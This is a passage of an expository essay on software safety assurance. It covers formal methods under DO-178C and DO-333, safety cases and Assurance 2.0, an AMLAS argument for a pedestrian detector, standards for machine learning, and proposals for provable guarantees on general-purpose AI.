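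Rushby doubts that it does. He estimated from reported incidents that recent aircraft software fails at about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He thought the massive testing of whole aircraft might account for a factor of 10⁻³, leaving about 10⁻⁴ for the standard. This division is speculative. If testing accounts for 10⁻⁵ instead, the same failure rate implies that one program in a hundred is imperfect.

### When a proof can replace a test

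Developers used formal methods on aircraft software before DO-178C, but they struggled to get certification credit for them. Much of DO-178B referred explicitly to tests, so a team that had proved a property often had to test it as well. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets formal analysis replace some tests. European regulators recognise both documents in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

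Rushby describes two conditions for this credit. The analysis must be sound, and the mathematical model must be a conservative representation of the software. For example, a model may include sensor readings that never occur, which can cause false alarms, but it must not leave out readings that do occur. An analysis that meets both conditions will not miss an error of the kind it covers.

A test is hard to replace if nobody has written down everything it is for. Level A requires extra tests that check each condition in a decision. Developers derive these tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code they cover. Besides exercising the code, this forces developers to write detailed requirements, because vague ones would not produce tests for every branch. It also exposes code that no requirement calls for. A proof that a program meets all its requirements could miss such code,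 so developers who drop the tests need another way to look for it.

The compiler is another obstacle, because a proof about source code does not show that the compiler translated the code correctly, and most compilers have not passed aviation's demanding checks for development tools. Rushby gives this as one reason developers must test the machine code so extensively.

Cofer and Miller, in *DO 333 case studies*, illustrate the evidence that formal methods can supply for a flight guidance system with two channels. They use theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which can calculate the possible range of each variable. These are the three kinds of formal method DO-333 addresses, according to Military Embedded Systems. The case studies are not a complete certification, so they show that the approach is feasible but not how much testing it would save.

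The National Research Council quotes Peter Amey, who wrote in 2002 that the SPARK language had helped Lockheed cut the cost of its formal FAA tests by 80 percent. Lockheed saved money because most of the errors were gone before testing began and the team had to repeat fewer tests, not because proofs replaced the tests.

Amey worked for Praxis, the company behind SPARK. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a slide presentation, lists him as a member of the group working on the supplement, along with people from Airbus, Rockwell Collins and the toolmaker AdaCore. These people knew the methods well, but some of their employers stood to gain from wider acceptance.

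Practitioners were not very satisfied with the older standard. The survey that found little enthusiasm for Level A's extra tests had a 72 percent response rate, and 76 percent of respondents said approving authorities were inconsistent. Only 7 percent called the guidance ample, while 55 percent called it barely sufficient and 33 percent insufficient. These answers do not show whether certified software was safe, but if two authorities can reach different verdicts on the same evidence, approval depends partly on which one a developer deals with.

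### Why aviation's record is hard to explain

When Rushby wrote in 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying safer through improved ground-warning systems, which had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

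Before the 737 MAX crashes, Rushby had found that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. The crashes fit that pattern. If he was right, developers are very good at the part of the job that DO-178C covers in most detail. The weak point is the earlier step, where engineers turn an aircraft's safety needs into software requirements. Rushby wanted them to apply formal methods there too.

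The good record does not prove that the standard caused it. Rushby lists several other possible causes. Investigators study every accident, and new aircraft resemble old ones. The few companies that make aircraft systems have long experience, and firms such as Boeing and Airbus have worked closely with their suppliers. Many of the people who oversee compliance for the FAA work inside the companies, so they may know the systems better than outsiders would.

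The National Research Council particularly emphasized safety culture. Developers who know that lives depend on their code tend to be cautious and to welcome criticism. A standard may strengthen this culture even if some of its procedures find few faults. An engineer at a large computer company told the committee that having to spend money on safety made managers more willing to consider better practices in general.

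This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the companies do not publish their internal data. Rushby saw that some of the favourable conditions were already weakening, as manufacturers outsourced software to companies in countries without a tradition of safety culture and supervised their suppliers less closely. If researchers could compare fault records from before and after this change, they might separate the effect of the standard from that of the culture.

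A good culture can also be expensive. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman praised the way the space shuttle's software was checked. The National Research Council cites an estimate that this software cost about $1,000 per line. Feynman thought more modern hardware and programming techniques could improve the system.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A single list of objectives suits airliners because they are so similar. It may suit medical devices less well, because a pacemaker has little in common with a radiotherapy machine. A list also says more about how developers work than about what they produce. Habli and colleagues argue that a good process does not necessarily lead to a good product. They cite John McDermid, who wrote in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not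 consider it conclusive. (German and Mooney's comparison of Level A and Level B code does not settle the question either, because of the doubts about when they did the analysis.)

The alternative is a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian". Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

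The committee that wrote a standard presumably had such an argument in mind when it chose what evidence to require, but it usually did not write the argument down. Rushby thinks this can hide gaps when a system is unusual, because the developer only has to supply the listed evidence. A safety case can fit one system exactly, but its writers may lack the accumulated experience that goes into a standard.

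*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an assurance case whose main claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. This rests on the claims that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all identified hazards and that they have developed the software to the right integrity level. The hazard claim is divided into one claim per hazard, until each claim is narrow enough for a test or proof to support it. The example also includes the assumption that engineers have identified all the hazards. If they have missed one, the main claim can be false even when every proof supporting it is correct.

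### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building assurance arguments about learned components. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) describes its six stages and adapts them to components that learn by trial and error. The original version suits a pedestrian detector, which learns from labelled images.

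The car in the earlier braking example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 50 metres to stop. The first stage of AMLAS, safety scoping, defines where the car will drive and which of its safety requirements depend on the detector. AMLAS assumes the requirements for the whole car are correct, so engineers have to justify them elsewhere in the safety case.

The second stage turns them into requirements for the detector. Suppose that pedestrians come into view at 70 metres. The car then has 20 metres, or one second, before it must start to respond, and its camera takes ten images in that time. The requirement might be that the detector recognise the pedestrian in at least one image. If it misses 5 percent of images and the misses are independent, it misses all ten about once in 10¹³ cases. But if one pedestrian in 1,000 is so hard to recognise that the detector misses that person every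 time, the car fails to respond to at least one in 1,000. The developers should therefore count how many pedestrians the detector misses rather than how many images.

In the third stage, developers set requirements for the data. AMLAS considers four properties:

- **Relevance:** the images match the conditions of use, for instance because they come from the same model of camera.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are correct.
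- **Balance:** no important group is too rare, such as children or people at night.
- **Completeness:** the images cover everything in the operating conditions, including people in wheelchairs or carrying umbrellas.

Developers then train the detector and test it internally, a separate team verifies it, and engineers finally test it in the car. A failure at any stage may send them back to an earlier one. A safety case for the detector might look like this:

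| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | What proof could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | The car can stop if it detects the pedestrian in time | Hazard analysis, braking tests | Proof that the car stops, given its speed, delay and braking |
| 2. Safety requirements | A detector that meets its requirements is good enough for the car | Analysis of speed, range and image rate | Proof that the detector's requirements imply the car's |
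| 3. Data | The images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Label checks, counts for each condition | Very little |
| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained a suitable network | Training log, internal tests | Training methods that make later proofs easier |
| 5. Verification | The detector misses few enough pedestrians | Independent tests on new images | Proof that small changes to tested images do not alter the answer |
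| 6. Deployment | The detector works in the car as it did in the tests | Trials in the car, log of errors | Proof about the monitor and the ordinary code around the network |

Proof is most useful for the parts that engineers can describe with equations or ordinary code, and least useful for the central claim that the detector recognises pedestrians. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000, the team in stage 5 would need to test it without a miss on about 3,000 different pedestrians who are representative of those it will have to detect.

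### Putting a number on confidence

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, try to calculate how much confidence test results justify. Their traffic-cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66 percent. They convert these counts into a belief of 0.956 that the claim about performance is true, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

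The uncertainty is tiny because the sample is large, but it covers only sampling error. The calculation would give the same result even if all the images came from sunny days. Herd and Heinemann therefore add more uncertainty to account for data quality. They have to judge how much to add, so the final number is partly subjective despite its decimal places.

They then update their confidence in the claim while the system is running. A monitor counts the cones that the detector misses, and confidence rises while the count stays acceptable and drops immediately if it does not. This could help with the problem of old driving records, because the safety case would change along with the conditions. However, the experiment took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. On a real road, the monitor would need another sensor or people to label the images later, and either could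 miss some of the same cones.

Changes to ordinary software are easier to handle. Yan and colleagues use templates to turn requirements in restricted English into formal statements, run suitable verification tools and insert the results into the safety case. Engineers can rerun the tools when the software changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to a robot that inspects nuclear stores, although the results from one of its two verification tools still have to be linked by hand. Such automation can keep a proof up to date, but an engineer must still notice when a requirement no longer suits the robot's surroundings.

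### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. Nancy Leveson and other critics warn that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. A standard at least requires developers to produce some evidence they might have preferred not to look for.

Rushby mentions a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found its safety case worthless. The people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

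Robin Bloomfield and Rushby responded to such problems with a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires anyone writing a safety case to look for reasons to doubt it, record them and deal with each one. They call such a reason a "defeater", and it can apply to a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For the pedestrian detector, one defeater might be that the test images include nobody in a wheelchair. The developers could answer it by collecting images of wheelchair users and testing again, or by narrowing the claim.

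Assurance 2.0 also assesses evidence by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. If a daytime test would pass 95 percent of the detectors that work at night and 95 percent of those that don't, passing it gives no reason to believe that a detector works at night, however good its score. If a night-time test would pass 95 percent of the detectors that work at night and only 5 percent of those that don't, passing it multiplies the odds that a detector works at night by 19.

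This is a good answer to the charge that safety cases merely collect favourable evidence. It is less effective against doubts that nobody thinks of, and authors who want approval may dismiss their own doubts too easily. An independent reviewer assigned to find flaws could reduce both problems, so the method's effectiveness depends on who applies it as well as on its rules.

### What standards say about machine learning

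Standards for learned components are newer and generally less demanding about proof than one might expect. The main documents treat formal methods as follows:

| Document | Scope | Status of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Aircraft software | Allowed, and can replace some tests |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Recommended for high-risk systems |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Recommended for high-risk systems |
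| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Recommended for high-risk systems |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles | Allowed as evidence in a safety case |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Allowed, but not required |

The three recommendations come from the summary by Fink and colleagues, who work on formal verification themselves. TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information and advice but sets no requirements. Fink and colleagues also point out that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks in safety systems.

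DO-333 offers little help with learned components in aircraft. Developers can use it to prove properties of the software that runs a neural network, but it does not solve the problem of tracing requirements to learned parameters.

UL 4600 relies on a safety case. According to Herd and Heinemann, it defines a valid argument as one that supports every claim with evidence based on objective data. UL 4600 also introduced the safety performance indicators that Herd and Heinemann use to update their confidence. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means the associated claim is false. For example, a developer who claims that a car rarely brakes without reason could set a limit on unnecessary stops per thousand miles.

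The EU AI Act is a law, not a technical standard. It requires high-risk systems to have risk management and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but does not prescribe proof as the way to demonstrate them. The EU has postponed these requirements. The Act also leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, so it would not directly determine what evidence a pedestrian detector needs.

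A recommendation to use proof is useful only if someone can write the specification. Fink and colleagues describe a workflow from the newer standards in which a safety engineer defines the high-level requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a specialist in formal methods translates it into logic. The three often have to repeat these steps because they use different concepts. The process suits a requirement such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C", but not "recognise every pedestrian", because the latter contains no measurable quantity for the control engineer to pass on.

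### Proof for general-purpose AI

This problem is worse for general-purpose systems such as language models, which have no single task to specify. Lee and colleagues give several reasons why traditional safety cases do not suit these systems. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so evaluators can only compare the system with people or older software. If a company builds a product on another firm's model, that model may change without notice, which can invalidate the company's evidence. Lee and colleagues include formal methods among seven families of evidence and expect a safety case to combine several.

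In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues made the more ambitious proposal that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. These would need three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

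Suppose an AI system plans how much electricity each power station should supply. The world model would predict the flow through every power line, and the specification would require each flow to stay below the line's limit. The verifier would have to prove that a plan meets this requirement for every level of demand the model allows. Operators would not need to understand how the AI produced the plan, just as a Simplex monitor does not depend on how the untrusted controller works.

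The main objection is that nobody can make the world model and the specification accurate enough for a general-purpose system. Engineers know the equations for power lines, but no comparable equations exist for how a patient will respond to advice or how a crowd will react to a rumour. "Harm" is also much harder to define than an overloaded line. Even a small error in the model could matter, because a system that searches for the best plan the model allows may find one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

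A guarantee is also no more certain than the world model behind it. If a proof puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but the world model has a one in a hundred chance of being badly wrong, the proof alone cannot justify a bound much below one in a hundred.

One reply is that the model only has to be cautious, not exact. The braking monitor needed only the largest possible error in its measured distance to an obstacle, not the exact distance. Similarly, the power-grid model could allow for a wide range of demand and for uncertainty in its own predictions, and operators could switch to a simple backup plan if the grid began to depart from the model. But the more possibilities a model allows, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. If a model allowed for every way a person might respond to advice, the verifier probably could not approve giving any advice.

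Another reply is that developers can start with narrow tasks and add others as their models improve. This is a sensible plan for power grids and factory robots, and AI may help people build the models and find the proofs. It does not yet answer the objection for a general-purpose assistant, because people want such an assistant to handle situations that nobody has modelled. Developers could still prove narrower things about it, for example that its surrounding software never lets it send a payment without a person's approval. That proof would still hold if the AI model changed, as long as the assistant had no other way to make a payment.
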